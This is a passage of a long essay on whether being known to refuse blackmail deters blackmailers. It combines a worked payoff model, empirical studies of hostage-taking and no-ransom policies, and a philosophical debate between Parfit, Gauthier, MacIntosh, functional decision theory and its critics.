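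The economist Robert Frank argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) that visible emotions can be valuable for this kind of reason. A blush may embarrass a liar by giving away the lie, but where people need to trust each other, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. In his model, people acquire tastes because those tastes bind them to actions that will later seem unattractive. Jack Hirshleifer named a similar idea in the title of *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. *Emotions*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, applies it to anger. Someone who will punish a cheat even when doing so harms him is less likely to meet cheats.

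The Countess's pride could work like this anger. Both make a person willing to accept a loss that a calculating person would avoid, and both deter people who can recognize them in advance. But a revealing face helps the Countess only if she really would refuse. If she is secretly desperate to pay, blushing as she tells the Baron that she never will could show him that she is lying.

People can also fake their feelings. *Emotions* quotes Richard Nixon on what he called his "Madman Theory", his plan to make the North Vietnamese think he might do anything to end the war. Once people know that a leader has such a plan, his rages are less convincing. Similarly, a woman who expects blackmail has a reason to practise seeming proud, so her pride is good evidence that she will refuse only if pride is hard to fake.

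A woman with real pride can't put it aside when an unresponsive blackmailer arrives, so she refuses him and loses 100, whereas a calmer woman who recognised that he was unresponsive would have paid 10.

It is still unclear how well any of this works in practice. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, traced the theory from the game theory of threats and promises through evolutionary biology, and said it was only then being tested in psychological experiments. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes that a spoken threat can change behaviour through beliefs and emotions, sometimes dramatically, where standard analysis predicts no effect. If that is right, the Countess's declaration that she would rather be ruined might have some effect on the Baron even though anyone could say it, but his threats would also be more effective against her.

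### When the blackmailer gets it wrong

None of this evidence is perfect, so some selective blackmailers will threaten a refuser by mistake. If they do so with probability *e*, the refuser loses 100*e* on average, so refusing is better than always paying only if *e* is below one in ten.

Unresponsive blackmailers reduce this margin. If they make up 5% of the people she meets, refusing is better only if the others misjudge her less than about 5.3% of the time. At 8%, the limit is 2.2%, and at 10% the others can't misjudge her at all.

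The comparison also assumes that selective blackmailers always recognise payers. A payer mistaken for a refuser escapes without paying. Suppose a woman's manner gives the right impression nine times in ten, whichever kind she is, and that one woman in twenty would refuse. Among those who seem likely to pay, fewer than 1% are refusers, so the Baron threatens them. Among those who seem likely to refuse, about a third are refusers, which is more than enough to keep him away. A refuser then loses 100 one time in ten, or 10 on average, while a payer loses 10 nine times in ten, or 9 on average. Payers therefore do slightly better. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, refusers do better only when the error rate is below one in eleven.

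The servant who would lose only 1 by exposing her gets the same impressions, but he needs only a 9% chance of payment to make a threat worthwhile. Even a woman who seems likely to refuse has about a 68% chance of paying. He therefore threatens everyone, and a refuser who meets him always loses 100, even if he has judged her manner accurately.

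## How real extortionists choose their targets

In the 2010 exchange, the defender of the Countess's exception said that most normal blackmailers leave alone anyone they can tell will refuse. Nobody can check this directly, because successful blackmail stays secret. Kidnappers face a similar choice, but their crimes are more public. Some governments have announced that they will never pay ransoms, which gives researchers something close to a test.

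### What the record of blackmail leaves out

The writer Katja Grace has remarked that she sees little blackmail, although many people have probably done things that would embarrass them and evidence of it isn't hard to get. She suggests two explanations. Blackmail may be rare because the blackmailer has to reveal his wrongdoing to the victim, who may react by telling everyone about it. Or it may be common but private, because most blackmailers ask for an amount their victims will pay.

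One of her readers pointed out that outsiders hear about blackmail only when somebody publishes the secret. Even then, they may not know that blackmail was behind the scandal.

The cases that become public are therefore a misleading sample. If the Baron threatens a hundred women and 95 pay, an outsider sees only the five scandals involving women who refused, and might conclude that blackmailers target refusers. If the Baron could identify those five beforehand and spare them, the outsider would see no scandals. The public record omits both the payers he threatened and the refusers he spared, and counting them would settle whether blackmailers leave known refusers alone.

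Kidnapping is harder to hide, because someone is missing and the kidnappers often announce their demands. The figures are still incomplete. According to *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, a study of kidnapping by insurgents, people tend to underreport the crime, especially in war zones.

Kidnapping also differs from blackmail in ways that affect the argument. The hostage is usually not the one who has to pay, so the target, in the sense used so far, is a government, an employer or a family. A kidnapper also does much of the work and takes much of the risk before making any demand. If the target refuses, the kidnapper has spent weeks or months hiding and guarding someone for nothing, whereas a blackmailer may have done no more than write a letter.

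### A government that says it will never pay

The United States has said since 1973 that it won't make concessions to terrorists who hold Americans hostage. Brian Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces this policy to a press conference held after the terrorist group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. The group's demands included the release of the man who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. Asked about the demands, President Nixon replied that the government would not give in to "blackmail demands". The kidnappers heard this on the radio or from others, and within hours they killed both diplomats and a Belgian official.

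Jenkins began studying hostage-taking in 1972 at RAND, an American research organisation, and later advised companies and churches on getting hostages back. By his account, the policy took shape without anyone comparing the alternatives. Washington first wanted to keep host countries responsible for the diplomats on their soil, and deterrence became the main justification only later. In the 1970s, Jenkins's team found little evidence that the policy deterred kidnappers, which led to what he remembers as frank exchanges with Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State.

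### When a pledge never to negotiate fails

In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. As Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of seizing someone and of getting what they demand, and attack if they expect to gain on average. There are four possible results: no attack, a failed attack, a seizure that ends in concessions, and a seizure that ends without them.

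Suppose, for illustration, that half of a group's attempts to take a hostage succeed. The group's payoff is −20 for a failed attempt, 100 for taking a hostage and winning concessions, and −10 for taking a hostage and winning nothing. Its average payoff per attempt is then 40 against a government that always gives in and −15 against one that always refuses. If the group knows that the government will refuse, it makes no attempt. So far, this is the same reasoning that keeps the Baron away from a known refuser.

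Suppose the group values publicity so highly that holding a hostage is worth 30 to it even without concessions. An attempt then brings it 5 on average, so it attacks even though it fully believes the pledge. The government can still deter it with better security, because the group loses 5 on average if only 30% of attempts succeed. But if the group also gains from failed attempts because it values martyrdom, neither security nor refusal will deter it.

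According to Sandler and Arce, the 1988 paper shows that a pledge works only under four conditions:

- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- Both sides know everything relevant, including how much refusing will cost the government.
- The terrorists gain only from concessions.
- Security is good enough to prevent successful seizures.

With the invented numbers, the last condition matters only when another fails, because a group that gains only from concessions and is sure to get none won't attack even an unguarded embassy. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of the four conditions fully holds in practice.

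The condition about knowledge is the least obvious. A government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. Suppose giving in would do 50 units of harm, through freed prisoners and future attacks, while refusing would do 30 if the hostage is a junior official and 200 if the hostages are a class of schoolchildren. The government will refuse to deal for the official but give in for the children. Israel, which also had a policy of not negotiating, was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974. The Reagan administration supplied arms in 1985 and 1986 to free three Americans.

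A kidnapper who understands this can look for a more valuable hostage instead of a weaker government, much as the Baron used his simulation to find the largest sum the Countess would pay. To deter him, a government would have to set severe consequences for itself if it broke the pledge. Sandler and Arce mention a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty.

### More kidnappings after concessions

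The best statistical support for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), which tested whether successful negotiations led to more kidnappings. It used a changepoint model to estimate the average rate of kidnappings and the dates when that rate shifted. It compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for paying, which it called "concessionaires".

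Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. In an earlier paper, *Hostage taking*, Brandt and Sandler (2009) also found that past concessions encouraged later kidnappings, and had the strongest effect of the influences they tested.

The 2016 paper doesn't compare countries that always pay with countries that never do. Jenkins reports how often somebody made concessions in each group:

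| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union except Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten "concessionaires" | 20.2% | 23.8% |

In the earlier period, kidnappers who held Americans got concessions slightly more often than those who held citizens of the ten countries with a reputation for paying. Other governments made some of these concessions, and Washington secretly made others. American practice came much closer to the stated policy only after 2001. Secret ransoms are probably missing from all four rows, since the governments that reportedly pay tend to deny it.

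The results for the two European groups are also less independent than they look, because eight of the ten concessionaires belong to the European Union. Concessions may not fully explain why kidnappings increased. An armed group with a safe place to hide its hostages can hold out for a ransom and kidnap more people, so its strength might explain both. Jenkins suggests that location may also have mattered, because many of the kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where al-Qaeda's kidnappers could find Europeans more easily than Americans or Britons.

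Still, the idea that one success encourages the next attempt fits several cases Jenkins describes. In September 1969, kidnappers in Brazil seized the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. Within fifteen months, other kidnappers had seized the Japanese consul general in São Paulo and the German and Swiss ambassadors. The number of prisoners freed in exchange rose to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss. In Lebanon in the 1980s, kidnappers released individual Americans as American arms reached Iran, but they also took new hostages, which gave them more people to trade.

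### Counting hostages by nationality

If kidnappers avoid refusers, they should take fewer Americans and Britons than other Westerners. David Cohen, then the US Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said in 2012 that hostage-takers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons. A Council on Foreign Relations article also says that kidnappers in West Africa are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but describes the evidence as largely anecdotal.

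*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the Washington research institute New America, used public sources to count 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The most hostages came from the United States (225), followed by Italy (148), France (143) and Britain (137). New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage.

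The most useful comparison is between Britain and France, which have similar populations but, by New America's account, opposite ransom policies. Kidnappers took almost equal numbers of their citizens. If refusing to pay kept most kidnappers away, we would expect a larger gap.

But these totals don't show how many people of each nationality kidnappers could reach. If twice as many Britons as French people had been living in dangerous places, each Briton would have been about half as likely to become a hostage, and the policy might deserve some of the credit. If more French people than Britons had been living there, the policy would look even worse. One large incident can also distort a country's total. In a different database, which Jenkins discusses, a single group in Niger accounts for 22 Italian hostages.

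Jenkins also made a comparison over time. He searched the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database and found 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016.

| Period | Kidnappings of Americans | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | 78 | 7.8 |
| 1980–1989 | 66 | 6.6 |
| 1990–1999 | 118 | 11.8 |
| 2000–2009 | 48 | 4.8 |
| 2010–2016 | 46 | 6.6 |

The database has no figures for 1993, so the true average for the 1990s is higher. Jenkins saw no clear pattern and warned that the numbers are too small for confident conclusions. The figures from before 2001 are also a poor test of refusal, because kidnappers who held Americans won concessions in almost a quarter of cases in that period. The lower figures after 2000 fit the view that refusing helps, but they also track events in Colombia and elsewhere in Latin America, where kidnapping for cash was common in the 1990s.

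Brandt and colleagues ask how many more people kidnappers would have taken if they had won more concessions, while the totals show only how many they took. Americans could be the most frequent victims under either policy and still be safer under one of them.

### Hostages captured by chance

The disagreement depends partly on whether kidnappers know whom they are taking. In a 2015 report for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton studied kidnappings by jihadist groups. According to Jenkins's summary, they found little sign that these groups targeted particular nationalities. Victims were often taken by chance. In some countries, criminal gangs seized anyone they could and sold the hostages to terrorists, who then worked out how to use them.

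The argument for refusing assumes that the extortionist learns the target's policy before choosing whom to target. A gang that stops a car and finds an American inside has already taken most of the risk. It might have preferred a Spaniard, but the US government's policy now affects only what the gang does with the hostage. It can let her go, though she may be able to identify her captors. It can also sell her, kill her, or keep her in case someone pays.

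The Baron has an easier choice, because even if he found the Countess's letters by accident, he can put them back in the drawer and lose nothing. So chance capture explains why refusal might not protect travellers, but it doesn't show that a blackmailer would ignore refusal.

Hostage outcomes suggest that ransom policy matters more after capture than before. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages but only 12% of other Western ones. In New America's database, these groups freed 81% of hostages from the European Union, not counting Britain, compared with 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. Of the hostages ISIS held in Syria, 14 of the 16 continental Europeans came home, but none of the four Americans did.

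Refusal isn't the only reason for the difference. The United States was fighting several of these groups, and some of them killed Americans for revenge. Britain's figures help a little to separate the explanations. Jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6% of theirs. Some of those other kidnappers wanted cash, and private parties paid them. The gap could mean that payment saves hostages or that jihadists are more murderous, and probably both are true.

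France provides a partial comparison within one country. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that attempt. But the numbers are small, some of the deaths happened during rescues, and France didn't stop paying altogether.

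### Kidnappers with other aims

Many terrorists don't need a ransom to gain from a kidnapping. Jenkins lists many other benefits. They can get publicity, gain status over rival groups, use hostages as shields against bombing, or frighten away foreign companies. They can also hold an American to put pressure on a different government, in which case American policy has little effect on their chances of success.

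Uruguay's urban guerrillas, the Tupamaros, often kidnapped people to embarrass the government and made no demands. In 1970 they demanded the release of 150 prisoners, and when the government refused, they killed their American hostage. They seized the British ambassador the following January, although they had good reason to expect another refusal.

*Four Myths About Ransoms* makes a similar argument about more recent groups, saying that most terrorist kidnappers begin with political demands and turn to money later. ISIS held 17 of its hostages in Syria for many months before asking for ransom. It then reportedly demanded 100 million euros for the American journalist James Foley, a sum it hardly seems to have expected anyone to pay. But ISIS released most of its continental European hostages, so it was willing to bargain over at least some of them.

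A group with such aims may even prefer to target a government known for refusing. Jenkins notes that terrorists sometimes make demands they know nobody will meet, which gives them an excuse to kill the hostage and blame the government. For a target who refuses, such a group is worse than an unresponsive blackmailer, whose threats don't depend on her policy.

Criminals can also have a reason to attack people who encourage resistance. Felix Batista, an American who had helped negotiate many ransoms in Mexico, disappeared in the city of Saltillo after giving businessmen a seminar on how to avoid abduction. John Parachini, who tells the story in his foreword to Jenkins's paper, writes that people saw his disappearance as a warning from the kidnapping rings.

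### Whether kidnappers could see the refusal

American policy is hard for outsiders to interpret. The government refuses to pay ransoms but has generally let families and employers pay them. It exchanges prisoners in wartime and has accepted concessions by other governments. In 1985, hijackers who forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some during the negotiations and 700 more after the last hostages came home. It claimed that the earlier release had nothing to do with the hijacking.

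The US government could say afterwards that it had kept to its policy, but a kidnapper would more likely notice that someone had seized Americans and that prisoners had gone free.

Of the 356 kidnappings of Americans that Jenkins examined, remote tribal groups or lone individuals carried out 18, and he thinks they probably didn't understand the policy. Unknown people carried out another 118. He believes these were mostly criminal gangs who wanted cash, and they wouldn't have cared whether it came from the government or a family. Together, these two groups account for 38% of the kidnappings.

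Even a well-informed kidnapper couldn't have been certain of a refusal. Suppose he expects to win concessions at the rates that Brandt and colleagues recorded after 2001, and that he gains nothing otherwise. With an American hostage, his chance is 10.7%, so the kidnapping is worthwhile if the concessions are worth more than about 9.3 times what he gives up to attempt it. With a hostage from one of the ten concessionaire countries, his chance is 23.8%, and the concessions need to be worth only about 4.2 times what he gives up.

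A kidnapper who expects five times his costs should therefore leave Americans alone and look for a hostage from one of the ten, while one who expects twenty times his costs should take either. A selective kidnapper may follow the theory and still take Americans, because he may still be paid even though their government refuses.

### Changing to a target who pays

The clearest sign that some kidnappers select their targets comes from Argentina in the 1970s. The government took a hard line from the start, so the urban guerrillas turned to companies. At first they demanded that companies give food to the poor or support other good causes, and later they demanded cash. The companies paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

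The guerrillas had good reason to prefer companies. Jenkins notes that the Tupamaros needed roughly 30 bank robberies to raise a million dollars, while the Argentines could get at least that much from one kidnapping. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate managers, the kidnappers took local employees instead, and the companies felt just as obliged to negotiate for them.

This case is much closer to what the defender of the exception had in mind. The guerrillas were violent and politically committed, and many people would have called them irrational, but they noticed who paid and changed their targets. Jenkins thinks the government's policy may have diverted kidnappers instead of deterring them. Diversion would still help the Countess, since the Baron would threaten someone else instead, but it would be less good for a government, which is responsible for everyone in the country.

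Sandler and Arce report that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately shifted from hijacking to kidnapping. This shows that terrorists consider their chances of success, though they have less reason to doubt a metal detector than a promise to refuse their demands.

### Laws against paying

Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time, which gave families a publicly known reason to refuse kidnappers' demands. Jenkins reports that the bans had little apparent effect on the number of kidnappings, but he gives no figures for either country, so it is hard to tell how closely anyone checked.

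A ban on ransom payments will probably work less well than hoped. It helps only if kidnappers believe it will stop families from paying, and a family that fears for someone's life may pay secretly and risk a fine or prison. Courts would find it hard to punish such families, and many people would consider it cruel to try. In the United States, officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could face prosecution for paying ISIS. Justice Department officials said they had never considered prosecuting them, and President Obama confirmed in 2015 that the government would not do so. A kidnapper who followed these events would have concluded that families could still pay.

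Paying secretly may also be worse for the hostage's family than paying openly, because the family has to negotiate without help from the police. When kidnappers seize someone inside the United States, families routinely pay, often with help from the FBI, which then tries to catch the kidnappers.

Yet kidnapping for ransom is not a serious problem there. Jenkins's explanation is that the police usually catch the kidnappers and the courts punish them severely. He considers this the most important influence on kidnapping in every country he studied. Brazil's government gave in to kidnappers each time, Uruguay's refused, and Argentina's refused while companies paid. Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, and Jenkins attributes this mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means.

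In the Baron's calculation, the risk of arrest makes an attempt less worthwhile, so a payer whose blackmailer would almost certainly go to prison may be safer than a refuser whose blackmailer has nothing to fear. The effect of refusal alone is also hard to measure, because a government that becomes tougher in negotiations often becomes tougher in other ways at the same time.

### How many kidnappers stay away

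The estimates by Brandt and colleagues allow a rough calculation of what share of kidnappers are selective. If concessions would lead to 87% more kidnappings, a country that refuses suffers 100 kidnappings for every 187 it would have suffered by conceding. Refusal therefore prevents 87 out of 187, or 47%.

| Increase in kidnappings due to concessions | Share that refusal prevents |
|---|---|
| 26% | 21% |
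| 57% | 36% |
| 64% | 39% |
| 87% | 47% |

Even the highest estimate in the strongest study in favour of refusing implies that slightly more than half of kidnappings would still happen. If New America is right that policy has no clear effect on who becomes a hostage, the share is even larger. Neither result supports the claim that "most" extortionists avoid known refusers, at least among terrorists who kidnap foreigners.

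Some of those who go ahead are probably selective kidnappers who hope that a family or another government will pay. If nobody ever paid for Americans, more of these kidnappers might avoid taking them. So the calculation probably overstates how many kidnappers would ignore a refusal they were sure of.

It also matters how much worse a refuser fares when kidnappers take her anyway. In New America's data, 43% of American hostages died, remained in captivity or disappeared, compared with an average of 19% for all Westerners. If 100 Americans become hostages under the present policy, 43 don't come back. If paying would raise the number of hostages to 187 but lower the rate to 19%, about 36 wouldn't come back. On these figures, slightly more Americans fail to come back under refusal than under payment, even if refusing prevents almost half of all kidnappings. It would have to prevent about 56%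 to break even.

This calculation is too crude to settle what a government should do. Terrorists would probably still kill more Americans than other hostages if Washington paid, so the calculation makes paying look better than it would be. It also leaves out the people killed with weapons bought with ransom money. Partly for this reason, Jenkins doesn't think the US government should pay, despite doubting that the policy deters kidnappers.

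The results are probably too pessimistic for the Countess. Most blackmailers who want money gain nothing from publicity, and they know whose secret they have before they make a demand. The Argentine guerrillas are a better guide to such people than ISIS is, and once they began to kidnap for cash, they targeted those who would pay. But the guerrillas could see that the government refused and that companies paid, while a blackmailer who holds one woman's letters usually has no such record.

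## Whether refusing is rational once the threat has been made

A known refuser can still get a threat, because a blackmailer may forget about her, misjudge her or make a mistake. The Countess counted on her refusal to keep the Baron away, but he has threatened her anyway. She loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses. Suppose she has no other secrets and nobody else will learn what she does, so refusing can't protect her later. Philosophers have disagreed for more than forty years about whether someone in her position should still refuse.

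### A useful disposition and a disastrous act

Derek Parfit answered that she should pay. His argument begins with a case he took from Schelling and used in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one until the man opens his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, since the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats no longer work on him, and he cannot call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone.

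Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence may not be. As Parfit writes in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he might beat his children because he loves them and burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts don't help convince the robber, who saw him take the drug and knows what it does.

Parfit's other example is closer to blackmail. He imagines sharing a desert island with a man who owns a bomb and always carries out his threats. Both men are transparent, so neither can bluff. The man uses the bomb to make Parfit his slave, and Parfit frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who ignores threats whatever the consequences. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit concludes that he was right to become a threat-ignorer, but that it would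 be irrational to ignore this threat and die.

On this view, a disposition (a settled tendency to act in a certain way) can be worth having even though it sometimes leads to acts that are not worth doing. The Countess was right to become a refuser, but now that she has been threatened, she should pay if she can bring herself to.

### Gauthier's defence of refusing

The philosopher David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the person to have. He was mainly interested in promises. If other people can see that you will break an agreement whenever it suits you, they won't make one with you, so you do better by being trustworthy. Gauthier concluded that keeping a promise is rational even when breaking it would benefit you. By the same reasoning, if the Countess did well to become a refuser, it is rational for her to refuse the Baron. Gauthier at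 first accepted the same conclusion in the coconut case.

In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, David Gauthier considered a country that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating would just add to the deaths. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that forming the intention could be rational, but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that retaliating would be rational too, because you can't accept a policy and reject the actions it requires.

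Parfit answered that the policy requires only the intention to retaliate, which discourages the attacker, and that any later retaliation is an unwelcome side effect. On this view, the Countess's disposition to refuse protects her by influencing the Baron before he writes. Once his letter arrives, refusing adds nothing to that protection.

In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) sets out another of Gauthier's arguments. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Intending to retaliate is rational because it prevents attacks, so retaliating must be rational too. MacIntosh points out that one could just as well start from the premise that retaliating is irrational and conclude that nobody can rationally intend it. If that is right, a rational Countess could not sincerely resolve to refuse, even before any letter comes.

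### How Gauthier changed his mind

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, compares Gauthier's 1984 view with the narrower one he held by 1994. In 1984, Gauthier thought that if forming an intention improved your prospects, it was rational to form it and then to carry it out. In 1994, he added that you must also expect to be better off carrying it out than if you had never formed it.

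Promises usually pass this test. If you agree to help a neighbour after he has helped you, keeping your word takes some effort, but you are still better off than if you had made no agreement. Retaliation fails the test, because a country that has to retaliate would have been better off if it had never intended to.

The Countess's resolution fails too. If she acts on it she loses 100, whereas without it she would have paid and lost 10. So on Gauthier's later theory she should pay, and she should never have resolved to refuse, even if she was very unlikely to have to carry out the resolution. Suppose the Baron mistakenly threatens one refuser in a hundred. She would then lose 1 on average by resolving to refuse, compared with 10 by always paying, but she would have to give up the resolution because of that one case. MacIntosh thinks this is a poor bargain, because people who follow the later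 theory accept a nearly certain loss to avoid an unlikely disaster.

Parfit discusses a version that covers a whole life, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better overall. Suppose the Countess's reputation has already kept away twelve blackmailers, each of whom would have taken 10. It has saved her 120, and refusing the Baron leaves her 90 worse off than paying him, so she is still 30 ahead and should refuse. If it had kept away only eight, she would be 10 behind and should pay. But she keeps those savings whatever she does now, so it is hard to see why they should affect her choice.

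Parfit makes the same point about the island. Suppose becoming a threat-ignorer once saved his life, but a rescue party has now landed on the beach, and he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. The whole-life version still implies that he should refuse and die. Parfit could see some appeal in staying loyal to a promise that has become a burden, but none in staying loyal to a policy of ignoring threats.

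Gauthier could instead have considered only whether the disposition is good for you at the moment you act. The Countess should then pay, as Parfit thinks. But the same test would allow people to break promises, since someone who could break one quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to do it. Gauthier would have a sensible answer about blackmail, but he would lose the moral conclusion he built the theory to support.

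### The disposition that pays changes when the letter arrives

MacIntosh thinks both of Gauthier's theories have a deeper fault, which he calls the reversion problem. The best disposition for the Countess is to refuse before the Baron writes, but to pay once he has written. If she should always act on the disposition that is best for her, she should switch when the letter arrives. The Baron can predict this, so her earlier disposition to refuse does not protect her.

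Gauthier replied that the victim had already allowed for the chance of failure when she chose to become a refuser, so she shouldn't count it again. MacIntosh objects that her situation has changed, because she might still have kept the Baron away when she made that choice, and now she can't.

The 1994 theory also has conflicting implications for her. It rules out intending to refuse, but implies that she should do whatever will make her life go better, which might include paying a hypnotist to make her intend to refuse.

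MacIntosh's solution is for her to change what she wants. When she resolves to refuse, she should come to prefer exposure to paying a blackmailer. If the Baron then writes, she will most want to refuse, so she will have no reason to go back on her resolution. The change is worthwhile by her original desires because it makes a threat less likely. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person would change in this way automatically, as people change their beliefs when they get new evidence, though people who are not fully rational might need the hypnotist.

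The new desire applies only to people whom her resolution could have made less likely to threaten her. If she learns that the Baron would have written to her no matter what she had resolved, she loses her reason for refusing him. MacIntosh reached this result by thinking about nuclear war, but it is very close to the exception that the commenter proposed in 2010, which was to refuse the blackmailers you could have deterred and pay the others.

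This solution explains better than Gauthier's how someone could keep a resolution, but it doesn't clearly answer Parfit, because he judged acts by a person's interests. Even if the Countess had learned to prefer exposure, it would still ruin her good name. Parfit could say that changing her desires was as sensible as taking the drug, but that refusing was still a mistake.

### Counting the prediction as a result of the choice

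Yudkowsky and Soares think that Parfit wrongly counts the results of refusing. They contrast their theory with causal decision theory, on which a person should choose the act with the best effects. The Countess can't affect whether the Baron has already written, so on that theory she should pay.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function, a fixed rule that turns her beliefs and goals into a choice. Someone who predicts her accurately is working out the same function, much as two calculators can work out the same sum. If one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should ask which output of her function would have the best results, including any results that depend on a prediction of that output.

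By this reasoning, the Countess should refuse even after she receives the Baron's letter. If her function's output is "pay", he will have predicted it and written to her, so she loses 10. If the output is "refuse", he will nearly always have predicted that and not written. If he wrongly threatens one refuser in a hundred, she loses 1 on average by refusing.

Her reasoning after the letter arrives is the same as it would have been a year earlier, so she doesn't need a vow or a new set of desires, and the reversion problem doesn't arise. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Gauthier's 1994 work among the ideas that resemble theirs. This is slightly odd because, by MacIntosh's account, Gauthier had stopped defending this kind of resolution by then.

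A causal decision theorist can reply that blackmailers of this kind reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that anyone can invent a situation that rewards a bad rule, such as a predictor that gives money to people who always choose the alphabetically first option. But they see a difference between rewarding people for how they decide and responding to what they will do. The Baron responds to what the Countess will do, and doesn't care whether she refuses because of a theory, a habit or a misunderstanding.

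### Ruin to save a dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz explains why he found this unconvincing when he refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting people, but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. You might well have avoided the threat by being a different kind of person, but not being blackmailed "isn't on the table" once the threat has been made.

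The case is an objection to functional decision theory only if the blackmailer is extremely accurate. Suppose ruin is as bad for you as losing $1 million, and that he threatens everyone who would pay. If he also threatens one refuser in ten thousand by mistake, refusing costs $100 on average and paying costs $1. Functional decision theory then agrees with Schwarz that you should pay. It recommends refusing only if he mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. A real person who meant to refuse and got the letter anyway would have good reason to doubt that the blackmailer was that accurate. Schwarz can stipulate that he is, but then we can learn little from the example about what to do with real blackmail letters.

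Schwarz also objects to how the theory evaluates refusing. The theory favors refusing because it makes blackmail less likely, so most of its value comes from cases in which nobody threatens you and you have nothing to refuse. To work out that value, you also have to suppose that your decision function gives an output it doesn't give. This is like supposing that a sum has a different answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to calculate what would follow.

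He admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises both sides accept. He also grants that refusers may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats, although payers do better once threatened. An engineer designing an agent would want to count both effects. But which policy does better still depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish followers of functional decision theory in particular.

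Schwarz would rather design an agent who follows causal decision theory but has different desires. In his story of Donald and Stormy, Donald might be so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in. Refusing is then the best act by his own standards, and Stormy has as much reason to leave him alone as if he followed functional decision theory. A vengeful streak would have the same effect, and Schwarz thinks evolution may have favoured feelings like these.

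This resembles MacIntosh's proposal, except that Donald doesn't have to change his desires for the occasion. It shows that a known refuser can exist without any new theory of rationality. But Donald refuses because giving in would hurt him more than exposure. That isn't true of the Countess as Armstrong described her, so Schwarz would still say she should pay.

### A threat sent by mistake

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, by the philosopher Richard Chappell, brought Parfit's argument to LessWrong with a story about two neighbours. Tom straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Tom can see the change and leaves him alone. One day a mental glitch makes Tom repeat the threat, Joe ignores it, and the bomb goes off. Chappell thinks Joe's decision to ignore this last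 threat was as foolish as Tom's slip in making it, even though the pill had been useful.

Chappell was arguing against Yudkowsky's advice to infer what is reasonable from which agents end up with the most money. He imagines a demon who tortures everyone above some minimal level of rationality. People would be better off below that level, but this wouldn't make an irrational person's actions any more reasonable.

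One reader who preferred standard game theory replied that Joe really needs Tom to *believe* that Joe will ignore threats. If Tom believes it, he makes no threats, and Joe loses nothing by having the policy. Each man's strategy is then the best response to the other's, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This is a good explanation of why the pill worked, but it doesn't help with the glitch, because Tom has now made the threat anyway, and Joe's best response is to shine the shoes.

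Another reader answered that the theories popular on LessWrong are meant for situations in which other people respond to what you would do, whatever your reasons. The demon responds to how people think, so his victims are not evidence against those theories. That seems a fair answer about the demon, but Tom normally responds to what Joe would do, so Tom's case needs a different answer.

What Joe should do depends on how Tom went wrong in threatening him. If Tom considered Joe's disposition but misread it, his prediction was mistaken, and functional decision theory implies that Joe should ignore the threat as long as such mistakes are rare enough. They would have to be extremely rare, because Joe would be risking his life to avoid shining a pair of shoes.

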